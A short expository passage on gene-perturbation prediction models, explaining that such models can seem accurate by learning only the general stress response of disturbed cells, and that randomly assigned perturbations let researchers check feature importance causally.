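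Raskutti and colleagues describe another problem with models that predict how cells respond when researchers switch off a gene. Cells react to being disturbed, whichever gene is switched off, so a model can look accurate after learning only the difference between disturbed and undisturbed cells. A ranking of genes from such a model would be useless for comparing genes, even if it described the model faithfully. These experiments do have a great advantage over ordinary data when researchers assign the disturbances at random. An association between disturbing a gene and a response then reflects a causal effect, so researchers can check an importance directly.
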